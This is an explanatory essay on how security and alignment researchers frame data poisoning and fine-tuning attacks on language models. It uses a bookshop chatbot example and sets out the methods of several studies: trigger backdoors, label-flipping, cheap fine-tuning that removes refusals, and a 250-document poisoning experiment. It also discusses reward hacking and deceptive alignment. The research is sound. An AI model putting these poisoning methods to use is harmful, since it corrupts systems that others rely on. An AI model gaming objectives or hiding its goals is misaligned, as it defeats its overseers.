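# How security researchers and alignment researchers frame fine-tuning attacks and data poisoning

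## Fine-tuning attacks and data poisoning explained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can influence that behaviour. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and a fine-tuning attack uses it to add harmful behaviour or remove the model's safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful output. They can be trained into the model, such as a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, or external to it, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

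Suppose an online bookshop wants a customer chatbot. It buys 20,000 customer-service conversations from an outside agency, uploads them to a model provider, and gets back a version of the provider's model that talks like a bookseller. The original model consistently refused to give away the endings of detective novels, which stands in here for more serious refusals. A month later, a member of staff notices that the chatbot answers in German whenever a customer types "paperback edition, please", and that it now names the murderer to anyone who asks.

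Security researchers tend to begin by asking who tampered with the data. The German replies look deliberate, since a model is unlikely to tie a change of language to one fixed phrase by chance. The bookshop will want to know who at the agency could edit the files and whether the agency's other clients have the same problem. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, tend to begin with how the model has changed. If it has lost its restraint about endings, it may have lost other restraints that nobody has tested yet, and finding the culprit at the agency would not reveal which ones.

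### How developers train a model, and who can reach the data

Models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model of that name, covers pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Other developers vary the details, but the order is typical.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the public web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Strangers can reach this stage most easily. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that an attacker can influence the data by posting on the internet. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be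 Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe an attacker who doesn't need a website, but uses automated software to leave comments on other people's pages and waits for a web crawler to collect them. This attacker cannot choose which pages the developer will keep, and the developer's quality filters discard a great deal. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a more targeted route in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their contents.

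The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to produce those responses. For a prompt x and response y, training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response. This quantity is close to zero when the probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The main reason poisoning works is that the formula doesn't depend on who wrote y, so training treats a saboteur's pair the same way as a careful employee's.

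In preference training, each example is instead a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to score answers. The reward model learns by lowering −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. An attacker can poison either method without writing any text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning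 that only swaps the labels "preferred" and "rejected", which reverses what the pair teaches.

Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned scorer with a fixed rule, such as checking that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This leaves fewer human judgements to corrupt, though someone still has to supply the problems and answers.

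Researchers disagree somewhat about how exposed the training stages after pretraining are. Hu and colleagues describe the data used in these stages as usually privately curated and safe. Sanderson and colleagues write that it often comes from third parties and that its integrity cannot always be fully verified. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It says an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of tampering with the web. The exposure probably depends on the developer. Olmo 3's recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 300,000 of the supervised examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations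 between members of the public and a chatbot, and about 7,000 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Outsiders therefore contributed to that data, though this may or may not be true at companies that keep their data private.

Training can continue after the developer releases the model. The bookshop added its own training stage, using data from an agency the developer had never heard of.

### Backdoors, malicious fine-tuning and benign fine-tuning

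The bookshop's two problems could have three quite different causes, which people often run together.

The German replies are a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. To plant it, someone at the agency could have added a few hundred conversations in which a customer types "paperback edition, please" and the bookseller replies in German. The model learns ordinary bookselling from the rest of the data and the exception from these additions. A tester who never types the phrase sees nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues use the same switch from English to German as a harmless stand-in for worse behaviour, and also use a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey attacks triggered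 by a long text template, a topic or a cue in another language, and suggest thinking of triggers as conditional patterns.

Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies poisoning with no real trigger, in which the model works the attacker's chosen content into its answers whenever a user asks for a certain kind of task. A bookshop chatbot poisoned this way might recommend one obscure publisher in reply to every request for holiday reading. Poisoning also predates today's chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues recount that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new messages. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without giving the victim any poisoned data, by building it into a finished model and offering that model for download. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning.

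Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning done on purpose to remove safeguards or add harmful behaviour. For example, a reader tired of a model withholding the endings of detective novels could write a hundred questions of the form "who did it?", put the murderer's name after each, and fine-tune the model on them. She needs no trigger, because she wants spoilers every time, and if she runs the model herself, she doesn't have to hide anything from an operator. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. Any harm falls on people outside the system. Spoilers harm almost no one, but the same procedure could remove a refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

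Benign fine-tuning has no harmful intent but can still weaken safeguards. The agency's 20,000 conversations may contain no spoilers, but they show a bookseller promptly answering whatever the customer asked, and a model that learns from them may start answering everything, including questions about endings. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that produce the old refusals, and nothing in the bookshop's data reinforces them. Li and colleagues call this kind of change safety alignment drift when it spreads across many inputs and needs no trigger. Drift can also make a chatbot so cautious that it refuses to say who wrote *Emma*. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that safeguards can fail through poor choice of data, without any attack.

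Malicious and benign fine-tuning differ in intent, which does not show up in the parameters and may not show up in the data either. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe two customers who upload the same harmful examples to a provider. One does it deliberately, hoping to make the provider liable for what the model then produces, while the other gathered the examples by accident and failed to filter them out. Huang and colleagues consider the accidental case more common, which is plausible, but they cite no count for it.

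### Fine-tuning APIs and open weights

The options for dealing with these problems depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The bookshop used a fine-tuning API, a service in which customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the model. It could instead have fine-tuned an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change.

| | Fine-tuning API | Open-weight model |
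|---|---|---|
| Training data | The customer supplies it, and the provider can inspect or reject it | The user supplies it, and the developer never sees it |
| Weights | The provider keeps them and runs the training | The user holds a full copy and can edit it in any way |
| Deployment | The provider hosts the model and can filter, log or withdraw it | The user runs the model and can switch off any filter |

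A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API can screen the upload, mix its own examples into the training data, test the finished model and monitor how customers use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine such measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does not defeat the whole defence. But Huang and colleagues explain that providers do not normally repeat their full safety training after each customer's job, because the cost would recur with every request. Screening also gives attackers a reason to write data in which no single example looks harmful, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists such attacks.

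A developer's last chance to safeguard an open-weight model comes before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, stresses that nobody can recall a model once it is out and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. External filters are even easier to bypass, because users can run the model without them.

Vassilev and colleagues group both settings under "model control", since in both an outsider can change the parameters. Li and colleagues separate attackers who can only slip examples into someone else's training data, attackers who can read and edit the weights, attackers who distribute adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), and attackers who can only upload data to a fine-tuning API and observe the results. This finer division is more useful for judging a defence, because a filter on uploads does not protect a downloaded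 model.

The agency's poisoned file, though, would harm the bookshop whether it used an API or its own computers. An API provider might have noticed the German replies, so screening meant to protect the provider from its customers can also protect a customer from its data suppliers.

### Threat models, trust boundaries and alignment

Security researchers make such distinctions explicit with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, know and can access, and what the defender controls. In Graf and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can use the web as any ordinary person can and can run publicly released data filters to see what gets through. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's code, data or weights. They want either to make the future model repeat certain claims to its users or to make the model worse.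 *PoisonForge* assumes an attacker closer to the target, who can insert a small number of prompt-and-response pairs into a fine-tuning dataset but cannot alter the starting weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the instructions given to the model in use. A defence that works against the first attacker may be useless against the second, so a claim that a model is "secure against poisoning" is of little use unless it specifies the threat model.

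A trust boundary is the line between the parts of a system an adversary can alter and the parts assumed intact. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter, divides a chatbot service into three zones, with low trust for the user's input, medium trust for the gateway that checks requests, and high trust for the databases and the model behind it. Poisoning makes it doubtful that the databases and the model deserve high trust. If the bookshop files the agency's conversations alongside its own records and trains on them, an outsider's work enters the high-trust zone and shapes the model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise application designers to treat the model as an untrusted component.

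Whatever lies behind the boundary needs three kinds of protection, which security textbooks call confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that nobody can alter or delete it without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when people need it. A backdoor can violate any of the three. The German replies violate integrity, because the model behaves as a stranger designed it to. A trigger that turned every answer into gibberish would violate availability, and one that made the chatbot recite customers' addresses would violate confidentiality.

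Malicious fine-tuning fits less well, because the reader who fine-tunes her own copy of an open model to name murderers has a system that does what its operator wants. Vassilev and colleagues address this by adding a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which covers getting around restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use. Their report excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it doesn't cover the accidental loss of restraint in the bookshop's model.

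Data poisoning falls within the study of alignment. Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour, and whatever inside the model produces it, matches what its developers and users intend, and a mismatch counts whether a saboteur or a careless purchase of data caused it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws a similar contrast in the terms of safety engineering, in which safety frameworks examine the harm a system may do, while threat modelling aims to protect the system from its surroundings. The two overlap, since a threat is one kind of hazard.

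The terms "security view" and "alignment view" therefore name tendencies in the literature, and plenty of researchers hold both. Souly and colleagues specify the attacker's powers as a security reviewer would expect, and their concern is the safety of the resulting model. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. NIST's vocabulary of attacks has a similar mix of authors, from its own Computer Security Division, the networking company Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

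## How two research communities formed, and the words they use differently

Teams that mix security and alignment researchers are fairly new. Research on AI accidents and research on backdoors in neural networks took shape in 2016 and 2017, and developed mostly separately until both groups began studying chatbots.

### Accidents and backdoors, 2016 to 2022

The usual starting point on the alignment side is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others. Philosophers had already written about the long-term danger of superintelligent machines, and the paper turned part of that worry into engineering problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists five of these problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

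A cleaning robot can illustrate all five problems. It may knock over a vase on its way to the dirt, which is a side effect. It may switch off its camera so that it sees no mess, which is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Its owner cannot watch it constantly, so oversight has to scale. It should not have to mop an electrical socket to learn that this is dangerous, and it may have to work in a factory after training in an office. Nobody in these examples intends harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, note that the 2016 paper treated protection against malicious people as a distinct, though closely related, field.

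Security researchers had studied poisoning for longer. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2008 and 2012 on attackers who corrupt training data to make the resulting model useless. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described a newer kind of attack in *BadNets*, one that leaves the model useful. In their example, a customer pays an outside firm to train an image classifier, and the firm returns a network that recognises traffic signs well but reads a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit. The customer finds nothing wrong when testing the network on ordinary photographs. Later that year, Xinyun Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to control the training. Without knowing the model or the rest of the training data, their attacker could add only about 50 images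 and make a face-recognition system misidentify people who wore a chosen pair of glasses.

The groups did notice each other. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which treated many security problems as safety problems. Carlini was known for breaking published defences, while Schulman and Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems*. According to Qi and colleagues, a workshop that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR noted the different perspectives of the safety and security communities and called on them to collaborate, which suggests they were not already doing so.

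### Fine-tuning undoes safety training

By 2022, developers were using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. Testers then tried to get past the refusals, but according to Qi and colleagues, early testers seldom used the adversarial attacks that security researchers took for granted.

In October 2023, several teams reported that further training could remove the refusals altogether. Xiangyu Qi and six colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public API, for less than 20 cents, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning models on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. A security researcher could read the first result as a cheap attack through a service the provider was selling. To an alignment researcher, the second result was at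 least as worrying, since it involved no attacker. All seven later co-wrote the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which argues that anyone managing AI risk needs both perspectives.

Alignment researchers also borrowed from security research. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, used a security technique when they planted backdoors in language models to learn whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Their question was mainly about training, namely whether developers could correct a model that behaved badly only under certain conditions.

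### Funding and official names

American government funders treated the two subjects separately. DARPA, the military's research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against adversarial attacks. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, which paid teams to build tools that inspect a finished model for a backdoor, or "Trojan". Both agencies assumed an adversary, as one would expect of military and intelligence funders.

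The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, also separated safety from security, but it funded safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It called for systems that remain safe under unusual conditions, and its list of undesirable behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes reward hacking. Its list of exclusions ends with research on securing such systems against adversaries. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, welcomed the money and described the call as a request for empirical AI safety research that had taken a year to negotiate. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million under the programme.

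Under these rules, a team could have applied for funding to study how 20,000 innocent conversations weaken a bookselling model's refusals, but not to study how a saboteur made it answer in German. This boundary is awkward in practice because the same call invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that outside testing would miss, and such a method might well find a planted trigger.

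NSF still funded security research despite the exclusion, which divided programmes but did not stop individual researchers from taking funding from both sides. Qi and colleagues acknowledge several NSF grants, and co-author Bo Li had support from both NSF and GARD. Lin and colleagues, who want a sharp distinction between safety and security, also thank NSF, along with the private funder Schmidt Sciences for a "Safety Science" award.

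The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Research on fine-tuning fits under either name. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, appears on the institute's website and shows how attackers can use harmless-looking data to introduce harmful behaviour. Alexandra Souly, a co-author of the paper, also led the study described earlier on how few poisoned samples an attacker needs.

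### Where the two groups publish

The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS. Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in reports from AI companies, and on the Alignment Forum, where posts don't need formal peer review. SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, attracts researchers from both communities.

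A paper's venue is a poor guide to its author's background, though. Some security conferences, such as ACM ASIACCS in its 2027 *Call for Papers*, discourage submissions that focus primarily on machine learning. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine-learning defences, selected 54 works, 28 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and only seven from the four leading security conferences. This is one team's selection, but it suggests that a lot of security research appears in machine-learning proceedings.

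*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the habits of security venues by devoting a whole section to its threat model. The attacker wants to get exploitable flaws into a victim's software without the victim noticing. The attacker may hold a stolen ChatGPT password or control a browser extension, but cannot change the model's weights or training data. The victim accepts generated code after little review, and the provider is honest. Because these assumptions are explicit, readers can dispute any they find implausible. Ryu and colleagues also call backdooring an "unconventional" threat model, because studies of it often assume an insider or some other privileged position. Poisoning can therefore seem exotic even to security researchers, who may reasonably ask why a criminal would tamper with training data instead of buying stolen passwords.

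Security conferences have also tightened their ethics rules, partly because University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system. The researchers wanted to see whether Linux's maintainers would catch the flaws, and did not ask them first. S&P accepted the resulting paper, but the researchers withdrew it in 2021 after an outcry. Leading security conferences then set up ethics committees. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that USENIX Security went further for 2026 and required every submission to include an ethics analysis based on stakeholders, the people the research could affect. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that S&P and CCS have also stressed ethical review in their recent calls for papers. Machine-learning conferences have ethics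 requirements too. NeurIPS, for example, has authors complete a checklist that includes questions about societal impact.

The two communities differ most clearly in how they disclose flaws. A security researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor before publishing, so that the vendor can fix it, and the two often agree on a date for making it public. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 80 peer-reviewed papers from language-processing venues on attacks and defences for language technology. None reported doing it, and 41 did not discuss ethics. About 36% provided no usable code, although security researchers expect a public disclosure to help defenders test their own systems.

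These figures describe computational linguists working on security, not alignment researchers. Many of the papers attacked older models or models that the authors had trained themselves, so there was sometimes nobody obvious to notify. Still, Lent and colleagues also found papers that attacked newer commercial models without mentioning that they had notified anyone.

Fine-tuning attacks make the custom harder to follow. If a researcher finds that a provider's upload filter misses a certain kind of file, the provider can change the filter before the paper comes out. But if the researcher finds that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples removes an open-weight model's refusals, the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

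Peer review is slow by the standards of AI companies. For its August 2027 symposium, USENIX set a submission deadline of 25 August 2026 and promised decisions on 3 December. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy shortens the wait by publishing accepted papers online as soon as it has the final versions. Even so, the paper by Ryu and colleagues describes ChatGPT's account settings as they were in June 2025. A company can publish a report on the day it releases a model, and an Alignment Forum post may take an afternoon. These faster routes give other researchers earlier warning, but readers have to do more of the checking themselves.

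### Who works with whom

If security and alignment researchers form two communities, they should coauthor papers and cite each other less often than chance would predict. No published study seems to have measured this. The closest study, by Roytburg and Miller, compares safety research with research on AI ethics, such as bias and accountability. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

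Roytburg and Miller's figure cannot replace the missing one. The twelve conferences include none of the four leading security venues, and the keywords for safety research include both jailbreaking and prompt injection and the shutdown problem and power-seeking. A security researcher who publishes at NeurIPS would therefore count as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller told the language model that filtered their papers to exclude work on traditional cybersecurity threats, but 112 of the 130 papers from SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, still passed the filter as safety or ethics research.

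*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) suggests a way to measure the gap between the two communities properly. It finds that researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they picked papers evenly, but it has no category for security. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms used in AI safety papers and finds a cluster about cybersecurity, which points to some shared vocabulary but does not show who wrote the papers. The evidence for two communities therefore comes from funding rules, conference customs and the researchers' own accounts, which do not show how wide the gap is.

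### Rival definitions of safety and security

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security along four dimensions. The first is what people are trying to protect. Safety researchers try to protect the world around the system, while security researchers try to protect the system itself. The threat models also differ, since safety researchers have mostly studied accidents and security researchers mostly adversaries.

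Past accidents are a reasonable guide to future ones, so a safety engineer can estimate how often something will go wrong. An attacker, however, looks for whatever the engineer overlooked. A failure that would happen by accident once in a million uses may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that cause it, so security researchers tend to plan for the worst case.

The last dimension is governance and liability. Airlines inspect engines to prevent accidents and screen passengers to stop hijackers, with different staff and rules for each. Rules written for one kind of risk may not cover the other. Qi and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices but had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Liability may also differ. An American court might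 hold a company responsible for harm from a model with no safeguards, but might not if the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian). Qi and colleagues warn that negotiators could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and later discover that they had meant different things.

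They found a similar imbalance in technical reports. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, an open-weight model released that year, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, always in a general sense rather than about the security of AI. A word count is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under another name, such as red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave). But readers of a report on an open-weight model had good reason to want a systematic account of what an attacker could do to it.

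Lin and colleagues propose a simpler test based on intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

A message sent over a network illustrates the difference between accidental and deliberate damage. Noise on the line can garble the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum catches noise but does not stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to go with it. To stop the forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical to that caused by noise.

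Neither definition is generally accepted. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls it "conventional (but not universal)" to classify misbehaviour on ordinary input as a safety problem and misbehaviour on malicious input as a security problem. The *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety, and some security writers treat safety as part of security.

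### One file, two customers

Huang and colleagues describe two customers who upload the same harmful examples, one by accident and one on purpose. These customers are a hard case for a definition based on intent. Suppose the file holds 500 conversations in which a bookseller reveals who the murderer is in a mystery novel. The careless customer is a bookshop that bought the file and did not read it, and the hostile one wants a model that spoils novels on demand.

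Under Lin and colleagues' test, the bookshop has a safety problem and the hostile customer has caused a security breach. But the provider can't use that label to judge whether the model is fit to release, because readers will see spoilers in both cases.

The label is more useful for predicting what the customer will do next. If the provider rejects the file, the bookshop will probably apologise and buy better data, while the hostile customer will rewrite the conversations and resubmit them until some get through. A filter that catches every careless upload may therefore fail against a determined attacker, just as a checksum does. The provider's response may also depend on intent: it might offer the bookshop advice and close the other customer's account.

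The story is harder to classify in a third version, where the agency put the spoilers in to cause harm and the bookshop uploaded them in good faith. Lin and colleagues would presumably call this a security failure, since they list poisoned training data among the attacks that security should prevent. But the provider deals only with the bookshop, so it would have to investigate the agency to know which kind of failure it had.

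The framework of Qi and colleagues works better here because it does not require a single answer. The harm to readers is a safety concern in all three versions, while the threat model changes from one to the next. Qi and colleagues also admit that adversarial and innocent use are hard to separate, since some people feed a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. Lin and colleagues do say that misuse often involves both safety and security, and their main aim is to match remedies to causes. Intent helps with that, but it is more useful as one part of a threat model than as a way to separate the two fields.

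### Words that change meaning

The same difficulty appears when a security researcher catalogues problems that have no attacker. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes each threat with a standard template: the attacker's position, knowledge and goal, and how long the attack lasts. The template permits three positions, which are an outsider, a user with limited access, and someone in the supply chain. For reward hacking, however, Chu lists the position as "None (emergent)" and the knowledge as "N/A", because the template does not fit a model that goes wrong through its own training.

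Chu was right to include reward hacking, since an agent that games its objective can do real damage with the tools it controls. But the usual security advice is to find out what an attacker can reach and remove that access, and reward hacking involves no attacker.

The term "deceptive alignment" shows the reverse problem. Alignment researchers generally use it for a model that has acquired its own goal during training and behaves well because it expects its developers would otherwise change it. Chu lists it as a supply-chain attack, in which someone trains a model to look aligned during testing and to carry out the attacker's wishes when a trigger appears. Chu's example is the backdoor experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted the behaviour themselves. The classification fits that experiment but leaves out the possibility they were mainly worried about, which is that such behaviour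 could arise without anyone planting it.

Several common words shift in a similar way. The table gives typical uses, and plenty of authors depart from them.

| Term | Typical security use | Typical alignment use |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Something an attacker planted, which a trigger activates | Often an experimental stand-in for any bad behaviour that appears only under certain conditions |
| Attack | A deliberate act by an adversary with stated powers | Often a test that researchers run on their own model to see how it could fail |
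| Robust | Holds up against an adversary who is looking for a weakness | Often means that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations |
| Safety | Often the model's refusals, which an attacker wants to remove | Avoiding serious harm from AI, including harm that nobody intended |
| Alignment | Often the training that produces refusals | A match between what the model is disposed to do and what people intend |

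"Robust" probably causes the most trouble. When NSF listed robustness among the notions of safety it would fund, it had already excluded adversaries a few lines earlier, and it meant resilience to rare events and unfamiliar settings. DARPA's GARD has robustness against deception in its name. A developer who reports that a model's refusals are "robust to fine-tuning" might mean that they survived fine-tuning on a dozen ordinary customer datasets, or that a skilled attacker spent a month trying to remove them and failed. The bookshop could rely on the weaker claim if it trusted its data, but the provider would need the stronger one because it sells fine-tuning to strangers.

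## The security view: an attacker breaks a stated property

A provider has to define what counts as a failure before it can claim that its model's refusals withstand attackers. Security researchers usually begin with an asset, something worth protecting, and a property it should keep. They then set out a threat model and ask whether the attacker it describes could break the property with the effort and money that attacker would be willing to spend.

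For the bookshop, the asset is the chatbot, and the property might be that it never tells customers who the murderer is. The attacker works at the agency and wants the chatbot to name the murderer whenever a customer types a certain phrase. He can add conversations to the file, but he has never seen the model and doesn't know what other data the bookshop will use. He can finish the attack in an afternoon if 50 extra conversations are enough, but if he has to rewrite half the file, somebody at the bookshop will probably notice.

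One successful attack refutes the claim that the property holds against this attacker. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because someone more skilled might succeed.

### Do harmless failures matter?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. Researchers often demonstrate one by asking how to build a bomb. Qi and colleagues recount critics' objection that the answers are naive and impractical. On this view, a paper that reports a 90% attack success rate may have shown only that a chatbot can give a poor version of what a person could find in a library. Treating each such answer as a serious failure exaggerates a mild harm and may draw effort away from failures that hurt people.

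Qi and colleagues reply that a refusal is a property the developer meant the system to have, so an attacker who defeats it has caused a security failure, even if the resulting answer is worthless. They defend "decoupled" research, which studies how to attack and defend a safeguard separately from the harm that follows when it fails. Their main reason is that models keep improving. A refusal that blocks a useless recipe today may later have to block a working one, and developers need to know beforehand whether it will hold.

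This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that today's failures are dangerous. Qi and colleagues describe the hazards from the jailbroken models of 2024 as moderate and say that a broken property can lead to harm but need not. The argument also depends on lessons from current refusals carrying over to later models, which developers may train differently. The critics' premise has weakened since 2024 because models have become much more capable, but their objection still applies to any paper that presents a success rate as a measure of danger.

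A safeguard can be useful even if an attacker can break it. Qi and colleagues point out that safety training reduces accidental harm even when it fails against attackers, and they recommend judging protection against accidents separately from protection against attacks. For example, a chatbot that an expert can trick into naming the murderer may still never reveal the name to an ordinary customer.

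Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on how researchers word the property. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model reply "Sure" to a harmful request when the request contains a trigger such as the word "xylophone". With more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Sure" and then stopped. This breaks the property that the model declines harmful requests, but not the property that it gives no harmful help. Two small open-weight Llama models did go on to give harmful answers, on average about five times as often with the trigger as without it.

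### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, who come from a government institute, an AI company and universities, apply this kind of reasoning to data poisoning. Their attacker can write whatever they like in a fixed number of training examples, in either the pretraining data or the supervised fine-tuning data, and wants to plant a backdoor. The backdoor has to stay hidden, so the model must behave normally and keep its abilities whenever the trigger is absent.

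In the main experiment, the backdoor makes the model produce gibberish. This would hurt hardly anyone, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. They could not do the same with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will give such answers anyway.

Each poisoned document contains up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Souly and colleagues scattered these documents through the pretraining data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the common Chinchilla rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and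 dataset. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in all.

Souly and colleagues tested a model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens, it equals exp(−(1/T) Σ log p), where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

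With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The number needed for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250, and it did not grow with model size. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

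Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the model switch from English to German. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread thinly across batches, so this is unlikely to hinder the attack.

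### Why a fixed number changes the cost

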